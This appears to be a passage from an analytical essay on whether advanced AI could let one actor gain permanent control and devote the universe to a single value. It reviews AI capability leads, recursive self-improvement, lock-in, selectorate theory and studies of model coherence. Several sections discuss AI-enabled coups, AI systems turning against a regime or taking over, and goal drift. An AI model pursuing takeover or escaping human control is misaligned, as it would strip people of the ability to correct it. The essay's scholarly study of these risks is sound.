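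Partners in such a group might worry that others in the group will later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to start. Davidson thinks the worry is less serious for allies who share an ideology, or for a single country whose government can keep it united.

Even a very large share of world output may not give a country control of the world. In 1820 China produced about a third of the world's output and Britain about a twentieth, but Britain defeated China in the war that began in 1839. A country with 1 per cent of output and a few hundred nuclear missiles might remain independent for a long time. Resources in space could matter more than output on Earth, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the planet. Expansion into space would increase a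 leading country's advantage only if its share of the solar system's resources exceeded its share of world output. For example, a country with 60 per cent of output that could claim more than 90 per cent of those resources could turn an ordinary lead into an overwhelming one.

### How large are the leads in AI?

Gaining control through technology or growth depends on getting well ahead, and so far nobody has stayed far ahead in AI for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks.

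These figures exaggerate how often companies overtake one another, because they also count the times a company replaced its own leading model with a better one. The scores are better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Fable was ahead of Astra on software engineering.

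The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average between 2023 and the start of 2026. The gap is similar in Epoch's table from the summer of 2026, where the best Chinese model is Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with a score of 153.2. It was released in May, six months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average delay since January at four months, compared with three in an October 2025 estimate. The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's figures from October 2026 show a delay of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which are more relevant to conquest than most of what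 the index measures.

Export controls are meant to keep such gaps open, but some chips still get through. Epoch also found that trade records from 2024 and 2025 were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

This evidence supports Hanson's view of how technology spreads, with two reservations. Public tests can't measure models that companies keep to themselves, so the real leads may be longer than the published ones. And Kokotajlo's argument is about how much a lead of this length would matter if progress were much faster. At ten times the present pace, seven months would bring nearly six years of progress at today's rate. The open-weight delay has risen slightly, from three months to four, so there is no sign yet that delays shrink as AI improves.

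### Does AI research feed on itself?

Whether progress will become that fast depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. The paper examines when this loop would make progress accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

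In their model, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. But as algorithms improve, further improvements become harder to find. On their rough estimates, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the effective amount of research. For that to happen, each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

They compare this with what has happened since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Staff at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point. A self-sustaining loop would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

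They also think the return per point is rising, so the average over the past two years may understate the current return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, good training data may run short, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026. In July, two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), which assesses the risks of advanced AI, that the evidence for such bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

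An acceleration that reached every leading company at the same time would not alone make one of them dominant. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a fairly small difference in technical skill could grow into a large difference in power. Whether it did would depend largely on whether companies slightly behind could still buy, copy or steal what the leader had found, and Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree about this.

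### Would rivals stop a leader by force?

Forethought's analysis of peaceful growth sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene. A rival that expects to become powerless has a strong reason to intervene. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining side attacks if it would lose more by waiting than fighting would destroy, and sabotage usually involves much smaller losses than war.

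Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to using AI to dominate the rest. A state could start with spying and secret cyberattacks on the rival's AI training, then openly attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb data centres. If every great power knows the others can do this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

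Large data centres are vulnerable to attack because they take years to build, use as much electricity as a city and are easy to see from space. But the record of attacks on nuclear programmes is mixed. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, which delayed the programme without ending it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that this led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and decided against it.

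Deterrence also requires rivals to recognise the danger in time. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI progress has no equivalent signal. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the point at which each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In this model, a developer can pass that point before any acceleration is visible, or make fast progress without reaching it. A rival could therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over an ordinary product if it acts on suspicion.

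Sabotage seems most useful against a slow, conspicuous bid for dominance that depends on huge data centres. It would be less useful against a leader whose advantage came mainly from better algorithms, because the leader could copy them to other sites. It is also a poor defence against a coup in the leading country, because foreign governments might see nothing unusual until the plotters controlled that country's nuclear weapons as well as its AI.

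## Would unified control last, and would divided power?

A ruler who could make control of the world permanent would have to win it only once, so rivals would have to stop every attempt. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, applies this reasoning to lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. He argues that a society without lock-in keeps running the risk of it, and that a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to bring it about.

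Suppose that as long as power is divided, there is a 1 per cent chance each century that someone gains permanent control. The chance that power is still divided after 10,000 years is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that someone has gained permanent control by then is about 63 per cent. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but halves every century, the total chance stays below 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2 per cent, however long civilisation lasts.

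| Risk of permanent dominance | Total after 10,000 years | Total after 100 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1% in the first century, then ½%, ⅓%, ¼% and so on | 5% | 13% |
| 1% in the first century, halving every century | 2% | 2% |

A small risk adds up to a large one over time unless it falls, and how quickly it falls matters more than its starting level. The calculation also depends on dominance being permanent. If a dominant actor had a 10 per cent chance of losing its position each century, and the risk of a new one arising stayed at 1 per cent, the world would have a dominant actor only about 9 per cent of the time in the long run.

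### What ended past regimes

No regime has yet come close to being permanent. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove four causes of past instability.

Foreign invaders have ended many regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Foreigners can also weaken a regime by being better off. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreigners.

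Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. Both could be right. Most dictators may lose power for reasons other than ageing, but when a regime outlives its leader, the next leader can change its direction.

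Some regimes fell to revolts because soldiers and police joined the rebels, stood aside or were defeated. Others gave way to values that new technology favoured. For example, farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

### How AI could make a regime last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and that some institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They ask whether that institution could keep its position and its goals.

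An institution meant to preserve its founders' goals would first need an accurate record of those goals. Writing records too little to tell us, for example, what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they never imagined. A future institution could instead store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed a huge range of difficult cases with the founders, and consult it whenever a new question arose.

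Errors in stored data are easy to correct by comparing copies. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With five copies it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with eleven about once in two billion. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost.

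Replacing human soldiers and officials with AI could make a coup easier. It would also help the institution stay in power, provided the AI shared its goals. Getting AI to share its designers' goals is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version. Its AI would need only human-level ability, and could be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban faster systems it didn't trust.

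To keep its goals from drifting, the institution could repeatedly restore its AI systems to an earlier state it had thoroughly tested. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each differently, and let them compare conclusions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

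Finally, the institution could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced AI chips, which together could probably do at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be less than 1 per cent of 2022 output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and AI could also make the world much richer.

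Such close surveillance is probably unnecessary. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving to settle unclaimed space. MacAskill adds that if a ruler could design the population to support him, he would hardly need to watch it.

### Feasible is not the same as likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution is feasible, but mostly leave open how likely it is. They accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could never change, even if they changed their minds. They are most confident about storing goals and resisting attack, and less confident about alignment and drift. Leaving aside hostile aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years.

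MacAskill thinks that some people in power would probably try to keep it, since leaders have done so throughout history. They wouldn't need to plan for permanent rule from the start. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether this works depends on how quickly the ruler's own risk of losing power falls. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first 10 years, the same chance in the next 20, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. It will fall eventually, but it has a 12 per cent chance of lasting more than ten million years. If the chance of losing power instead halves from each period to the next, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

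### Would the values of learning systems stay the same?

Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing it and it gradually stops working well.

Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* develops this worry in more detail. An AI's goals would be fairly easy to keep fixed if they were written down in one place, separate from its other knowledge. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and competing impulses, and the same may be true of an AI that learns from experience. Learning something new could then change its goals. Tomasik adds that digital minds are much easier to edit than brains, so values might change faster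 than they do now without a determined effort to prevent it.

Tomasik quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI that improves itself. If every change carries a small, independent risk of corrupting the AI's goals, a billion changes will almost certainly corrupt them. With a risk of one in a million per change, the chance of corruption is 63 per cent after a million changes. Yudkowsky's solution is for the AI to prove that each change is safe before making it. Tomasik doubts that this is possible for systems that learn, because even their designers often can't interpret them.

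Restoring the AI to a tested state would reduce the problem without any proofs. If the institution did this after every thousand changes, the chance of corruption in each run would be about 0.1 per cent, and comparing the AI with other copies would usually reveal any corruption. This works against random drift, but not against a discovery or a philosophical argument that changes every copy in the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI away from such ideas and, in the extreme case, stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

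An institution that stopped progress would give up a lot, and if it stopped too early it might never leave Earth. But a dominant actor could stagnate without being overtaken, because it would have no rivals. Competing AI systems might not have that option. Tomasik notes that they may have to improve quickly even if this makes their goals less stable. Drift is therefore harder to prevent when power is divided.

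Drift also wouldn't necessarily end unified control, because a ruler whose values change can stay in power, though he may use the galaxies differently. Control would break down if parts of the regime drifted in different directions and came into conflict. To avoid this, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having a central authority interpret the goals for everyone. That would be difficult for a regime spread over many galaxies, because messages would take millions of years to arrive.

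Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has built the kind of AI they are arguing about. The case for stability is strongest for a regime that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate. A regime that keeps learning and expands across space would be much harder to hold together.

### Divided power could become permanent too

Karnofsky thinks that technology could remove most causes of instability but is less likely to remove military competition. He describes three ways military competition might still end. Whoever first develops advanced AI might take over, the great powers might agree to divide the galaxy, or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Only a takeover would create a dominant actor, while the other two outcomes could make divided power permanent.

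If divided power can also become permanent, the cumulative risk of permanent control is lower. Suppose that in each century there is a 1 per cent chance that someone gains permanent control and a 3 per cent chance that divided power becomes permanent. One or the other will happen eventually, but the chance that it is permanent control is only one in four. If divided power could never become permanent, permanent control would eventually be certain.

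Defence dominance occurs when technology makes holding territory much easier than seizing it. In the past it has always been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers learned to overcome them. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, who were safe from farming peoples until somebody could reach them by ship. But MacAskill points out that if civilisation eventually discovers every important technology, there will be no new weapons to upset the balance. If defence has the advantage at that point, it could keep that advantage indefinitely.

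Distance may favour defenders in space. An attacker has to accelerate its forces to an enormous speed and slow them down again on arrival, while the defender can use the energy of a whole star. However, destroying a settlement is easier than capturing it. A one-kilogram object travelling at half the speed of light has as much energy as about three megatons of TNT. Jordan Stone argues in a LessWrong discussion that most dangers to a whole galaxy would either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. If so, a group might be able to protect its stars from conquest but not from destruction, and would have a strong reason to want an authority that could control everyone's weapons. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether the most advanced technology would favour defence.

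If attackers keep the advantage, divided power remains at risk. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought until one wiped out another. Their competition could keep changing the world, and there would still be a chance that one of them might win outright.

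Shares of power can also change without a war. Paul Christiano has suggested that once AI does most of the work, people who own a given share of the world's wealth could expect to keep that share. Tomasik replies that some investments do better than others, so the actual shares would still fluctuate, and that coalitions may form to take wealth from whoever has the most. If wealth kept fluctuating widely at random for long enough, one owner would probably end up with almost everything, so divided power needs some protection against bad luck as well as conquest. Someone who started with 10 per cent of the wealth would have about a 10 per cent chance of being that owner.

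### Ships that nobody can call back

Settling space might provide this protection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of many independent groups sending waves of settlers in different directions. After that, it may never again be possible to bring them all under one authority, even if nearly everyone wants it.

The speed of light makes an early start hard to overcome. Suppose one fleet leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and another follows a century later at 99.9 per cent. The second fleet catches up only after travelling about 11,000 light years. By then the first could have left settlers at a great many stars. If those stars are easy to defend, arriving later with a better fleet won't help much.

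But an early start is as useful to a single actor as to many. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies we can reach. Each craft could carry an AI and the tools to build an industry. A ruler who controlled the world for only a decade could determine how most of the reachable universe was used if he launched these craft before he fell. Defence dominance preserves whatever distribution of territory exists when it begins, so it would make divided power permanent only if several groups had already secured territory.

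### Negotiating across millions of light years

Groups that had spread across many galaxies could still try to cooperate. Tomasik imagines an assembly at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. Groups in the most distant galaxies would send digital minds as their representatives. These would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decision would take another 55 million years to travel back. He calculates that about 10,000 such rounds could take place in a trillion years, though he notes that this ignores the expansion of space.

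The expansion of the universe limits how many rounds the assembly could hold. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that gravity binds our galaxy only to the 54 other members of the Local Group, while the distances to galaxies outside it keep growing. A signal sent today can never reach anything that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. If the parts of the supercluster move apart at the average rate, a message going back and forth can cover only 16.5 billion light years, measured by today's distances. Each round takes 110 million light years of travel, which allows about 150 rounds. The galaxies could hold more rounds by sending new representatives before the old ones returned, but the new representatives would know less about what the assembly had already decided.

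Checking that everyone kept their promises would be even harder. Tomasik suggests that the assembly could send inspectors, but a cheating galaxy could destroy them and might be able to hide this from the next assembly. He thinks putting every faction in every galaxy might work better, because local rivals could watch each other. But one faction might eliminate the others in its galaxy, and it isn't clear that anyone elsewhere would find out or could do anything about it.

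Bargaining within one galaxy would be much easier. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a round of negotiations would take roughly 100,000 years instead of 110 million. Most of its stars are probably much closer together than the galaxy's full width.

Tomasik concludes that an agreement would be easiest to reach before anyone sends out the first probes. The factions could each take their own region of space, or they could agree on a single mixture of their values and send it everywhere. He favours the single mixture because no faction could then gain by cheating and settling more than its fair share.

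The parties would still have to trust the machines that carried out the agreement. MacAskill thinks two countries could let AI enforce a treaty between them if each could check the other's military and police systems. Assadi cites the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hid malicious code in programs that looked harmless, as a reason for caution. Contestants wrote software that was supposed to tell nuclear disarmament inspectors whether an object was a real warhead. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material in it, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

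A treaty that machines could enforce against every party would also blur the distinction between unified and divided power. An AI that could overrule all the signatories would be a dominant actor, even if its only task was to protect their borders. The parties could rely on defence dominance instead, but then they could not punish a group millions of light years away for breaking the agreement.

Both approaches require the settlers, or the machines they send, to keep their original goals for a very long time. Tomasik doubts that complex learning systems could do this for billions of years, and thinks galaxies that don't communicate might develop different goals and eventually fight. Ord calculates that after about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will make it impossible to travel or signal from one group of galaxies to another. After that, no ruler could control more than one group,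 and no group could change another's values.

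## Would an actor in full control pursue only one value?

Suppose someone gains control of everything within reach and keeps it. The political argument has no premise about what they would then do. A government that answers to many people has to please them, a lone human ruler can do as she likes, and an AI system might have almost any goal.

Control by one agency could even favour variety. Bostrom points out that if a singleton goes wrong, it has no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or set it a better example. A well-meaning one might therefore maintain different societies in different regions as a safeguard. But this safeguard would not need most of the galaxies, so it is little evidence of how the singleton would use the rest.

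### Rulers who need supporters

At present, every ruler depends on generals, police chiefs and officials to carry out orders, and they can ask for something in return. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues treat every government as a version of this bargain in their selectorate theory, described in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy. The winning coalition is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The leader spends revenue on private goods, which only the coalition receives, and on public goods, which benefit everyone, and keeps whatever is left for her own purposes.

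In their example, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give them $100 each, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good.

How much she has to spend depends on what a challenger can offer. He can promise the whole $1,000 to the people who bring him to power, but once in office he will choose his coalition again and may drop them. Suppose the selectorate has 1,000 members, the leader needs 10 of them, and supporters value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. A defector would get $100 now, but would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being paid in any later year. In a simplified version of the model, where people value every dollar equally, a little over $10 a year is enough to keep each supporter loyal, so the leader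 spends $101 and keeps $899.

If she needed 500 supporters, she and the challenger would both offer the public good. Everyone would benefit from it whether or not they belonged to the coalition, so her supporters would risk nothing by defecting, and she would have to spend the entire $1,000 to keep them. A world democracy would therefore leave its leaders little to spend on pursuing a single value of their own, though the voters might also want to pursue a single value.

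A small ruling group is much weaker protection. The leader in the example keeps 90 per cent of the revenue, and if her supporters valued next year's income at 99 per cent of this year's, she would keep 99 per cent. Patient supporters accept less because they care more about the risk of exclusion. Supporters who expected to live for millions of years might be very patient. However, the result assumes that the challenger can't make binding promises. Superintelligent AI might make unbreakable contracts possible. He could then guarantee ten supporters $100 a year each permanently, and the leader would have to match him.

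According to the Independent Institute, autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders, which fits the idea that small coalitions are easier to keep loyal. But *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the theory's main book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), measures the two groups badly, and that neither group means much in autocracies where formal rules for replacing a leader don't exist or don't matter. These are good reasons to distrust precise claims about how long dictators last, but a ruler must still satisfy the people who could bring her down.

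### Rulers who need nobody

Automation might remove a ruler's dependence on other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. States that live off oil already depend less on their citizens than states that live off taxes. A ruler with the obedient robot army and police force described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) would need no coalition of supporters to stay in power, and could keep nearly everything.

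Her supporters might see this coming and demand a permanent share while she still needed them. But they would face the commitment problem that Powell describes between states, because they would lose the power to enforce her promise as the robots arrived.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI agents may break the law or turn against the regime, and a government can't motivate or punish them as it would a person. Automation would also leave many citizens without jobs and with little reason to be loyal.

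Unemployed citizens are unlikely to overthrow a ruler whose robots obey her. Disobedient robots are a more serious threat, and they could well prevent a dictator from becoming dominant. But a ruler who had already secured lasting control would presumably have solved that problem. If she hadn't, and the AI systems took over, the future of the world would depend on their goals rather than hers.

### What one person would want

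A ruler with no supporters to reward would probably still want many things, as most people do. In Forethought's essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe people as having "a bunch of things they like", including their own power. A dictator might want comfort, safety, admiration, a good life for her children and the triumph of her religion. Several of these wants are satiable. Beyond some point, for example, another palace would add little to her comfort.

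If she cared about doing right, she might also hedge between moral theories. Bostrom proposed a way to do this in 2009, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed it in a 2021 report. The ruler imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. To encourage bargaining, they act as if each proposal's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, so even a theory with few delegates has something to trade.

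Suppose she is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which only pleasure has value, and 40 per cent confident in one on which only knowledge does. On each theory, value rises in proportion to resources, and she thinks the stakes are equal. If she maximises expected value, giving a share x of the resources to pleasure and the rest to knowledge is worth 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, so she gives everything to pleasure. In the parliament, the knowledge party could hold out for 40 per cent of the resources, or for a 40 per cent chance of getting them all. The first bargain would produce a mixed outcome, but the second would still give everything to one value, so hedging doesn't guarantee a mixture.

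It gives a stranger result if one of the theories is easy to satisfy. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in an ordinary morality that requires only one flourishing galaxy, and 10 per cent confident in total utilitarianism. The delegates can give one galaxy to the first theory and all the others to the second, so almost the whole reachable universe would go to a theory she thinks is probably false. The division is the same as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's deal over the Milky Way, but it happens within one person's mind.

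Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving easily satisfied views a small share, because doing so takes few resources, but they doubt that many people in power would be interested in this kind of reflection. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. A ruler with superintelligent advisers could do the same.

### What abundance does to plural aims

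A ruler with many wants may still spend nearly everything on one of them. Suppose that spending c units of wealth on comforts gives her 1,000 × ln(c) units of satisfaction, while spending g units on some linear good gives her g. The next unit spent on comforts adds 1,000/c, which is more than the 1 she would get from the linear good until she has spent 1,000 on comforts. After that, every further unit gives her more satisfaction if she spends it on the linear good.

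| Total wealth | Spent on comforts | Spent on the linear good | Linear good's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 99.9999% |

She could put almost all her money into the linear good even if she wanted it only weakly. If she cared about it a thousand times less, she would spend the first million on comforts, but with a billion she would still put 99.9 per cent into the linear good.

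The second want doesn't have to be linear either. If spending g on it gave her 20√g instead of g, it would take 50 per cent of her spending at a wealth of 20,000, about 91 per cent at 1.1 million and 99 per cent at 101 million. Its share grows because its returns diminish more slowly than those of her other wants. If two wants tie for slowest, both keep a share. A ruler who valued pleasure at 3 × ln(x) and knowledge at ln(y) would spend 75 per cent on pleasure and 25 per cent on knowledge, however rich she became.

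Some people take the abundance argument as a reason for optimism. Selfish wants seem easy to satisfy, so even a mildly altruistic ruler who controlled the universe should devote almost all of its resources to doing good. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources would go to the preference with the most slowly diminishing returns, but they warn that it might not be altruistic. A ruler could think that 2,000 blissful copies of herself are twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or build more and more shrines to herself. She could also want more of something than a rival has, but she might lose interest in that if she had no rivals.

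They test the optimistic version against the behaviour of billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion. A real return of 5 per cent would bring in $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Within rich countries, people may even give a smaller share of their money as they get richer.

The 6 per cent figure is weak evidence about a ruler of galaxies, as Moorhouse and MacAskill accept. It also doesn't show that billionaires spend the rest on themselves. They probably leave most of it invested, and some plan to give it away later. Others may never tire of controlling a growing company. A ruler like that might keep acquiring galaxies without deciding what to use them for.

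The argument also assumes that the ruler has at least one desire that more galaxies would help to satisfy. Without one, she might leave most of the universe alone. That outcome would be neither single-value optimisation, which requires using most of the resources within reach, nor the mixed world that political competition is expected to produce.

Large groups may be less uniform. In a world democracy, the want that diminishes most slowly as it is satisfied might differ from citizen to citizen. The result would depend on whether citizens received shares to use as they liked or voted on a single plan for everyone. If they voted on a single plan, a majority could forbid uses of space that only a minority valued.

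### What an AI system would want

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an AI could use this skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on one beach. The paperclip maximiser sounds absurd partly because we expect a very intelligent being to want something better, but the thesis implies that it need not.

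Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also leaves open whether some goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Even if this indifference is irrational, Bostrom thinks such a man could be extremely good at getting what he wants.

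The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that an AI built by people is likely to have only one goal. Bostrom thought an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but he wrote this before language models, which learn a great deal about human values from their training text. He also argues that an AI might simplify its own goals, because it would gain by deleting any part that is too unlikely to matter to justify the resources needed to store it.

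*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis in terms of training, saying that making a system very capable doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation of capability from goals and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, which determine what it learns, so intelligence always comes with values. This may be true of animals, but it isn't clear why it must be true of artificial systems. Bostrom expects evolved aliens to care about things like food, injury and offspring, but stresses that an artificial mind need not. The paper's argument would be stronger if it showed that training gives AI systems many values, as evolution gave us, which can be tested at least roughly.

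### Do trained systems behave like maximisers?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer. They then estimated a score for each event, choosing the scores that best explained the answers. These scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A preferred to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three events. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

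These models looked more like maximisers as they grew, but they valued many goods rather than one. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of a good, its value usually followed a curve close to a × ln(N) + b. An agent that maximised a sum of such curves would, like the ruler who splits her wealth 75 to 25, go on dividing its resources however much it had. It would be rash to rely on this, because the curves come from answers to hypothetical questions and nobody knows whether they would hold for galaxies. If even one good among hundreds had linear value, nearly all of the agent's resources would go to that good as its resources grew.

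Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. If a model answers the same question 30 times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is systematic, as it would be if it were pursuing the wrong goal. If it picks different options each time, the error is random. They measured the fraction of error that was random on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. This fraction rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was lower for larger models on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed about the same or rose with model size, though this last trend was noisy.

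In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their reliability in going there. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

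The two sets of results are compatible, because a system can rank one-sentence scenarios consistently and still act erratically over a long task. Both concern models well behind those of late 2026. Hägele and colleagues tested models on tasks with a clear right answer, and believe the training goals for these tasks were not badly wrong. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a system on the wrong goal, systematic error would dominate, because the system's other errors should shrink as it becomes more capable.

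Random errors may also matter less for an AI that already controls the world. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 100 independent attempts cuts it to a hundredth. They consider averaging impractical for actions that can't be undone. But an AI without rivals would have no reason to hurry, and it could compare plans from thousands of copies of itself before launching any spacecraft.

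An unusually coherent AI is also much more likely than a typical one to gain lasting control of the world. Unless people simply handed it power, an AI would have to carry out a plan with many steps while people tried to stop it, which the systems in these experiments do badly. A coherent AI could still want either one thing or many. If it wanted many, its use of the galaxies would still depend on whether the returns from satisfying one want diminished more slowly than the returns from satisfying the others.

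## Would divided power produce a mixed world?

A hundred rulers who all wanted hedonium would fill the galaxies with it just as surely as one would. The third premise of the political argument, that compromise leads to a mixed world, therefore holds only if rivals still want different things when they bargain. The outcome also depends on what they trade, because a party may give up nearly the whole universe to get the small part it cares about.

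### Will people come to agree?

In Forethought's essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power will converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. For the political argument, the shared view need not be correct, since a shared mistake would unite people just as well. Agreement also need not make the world uniform. If everyone accepted MacAskill's Saturation View, for example, they would fill the galaxies with variety.

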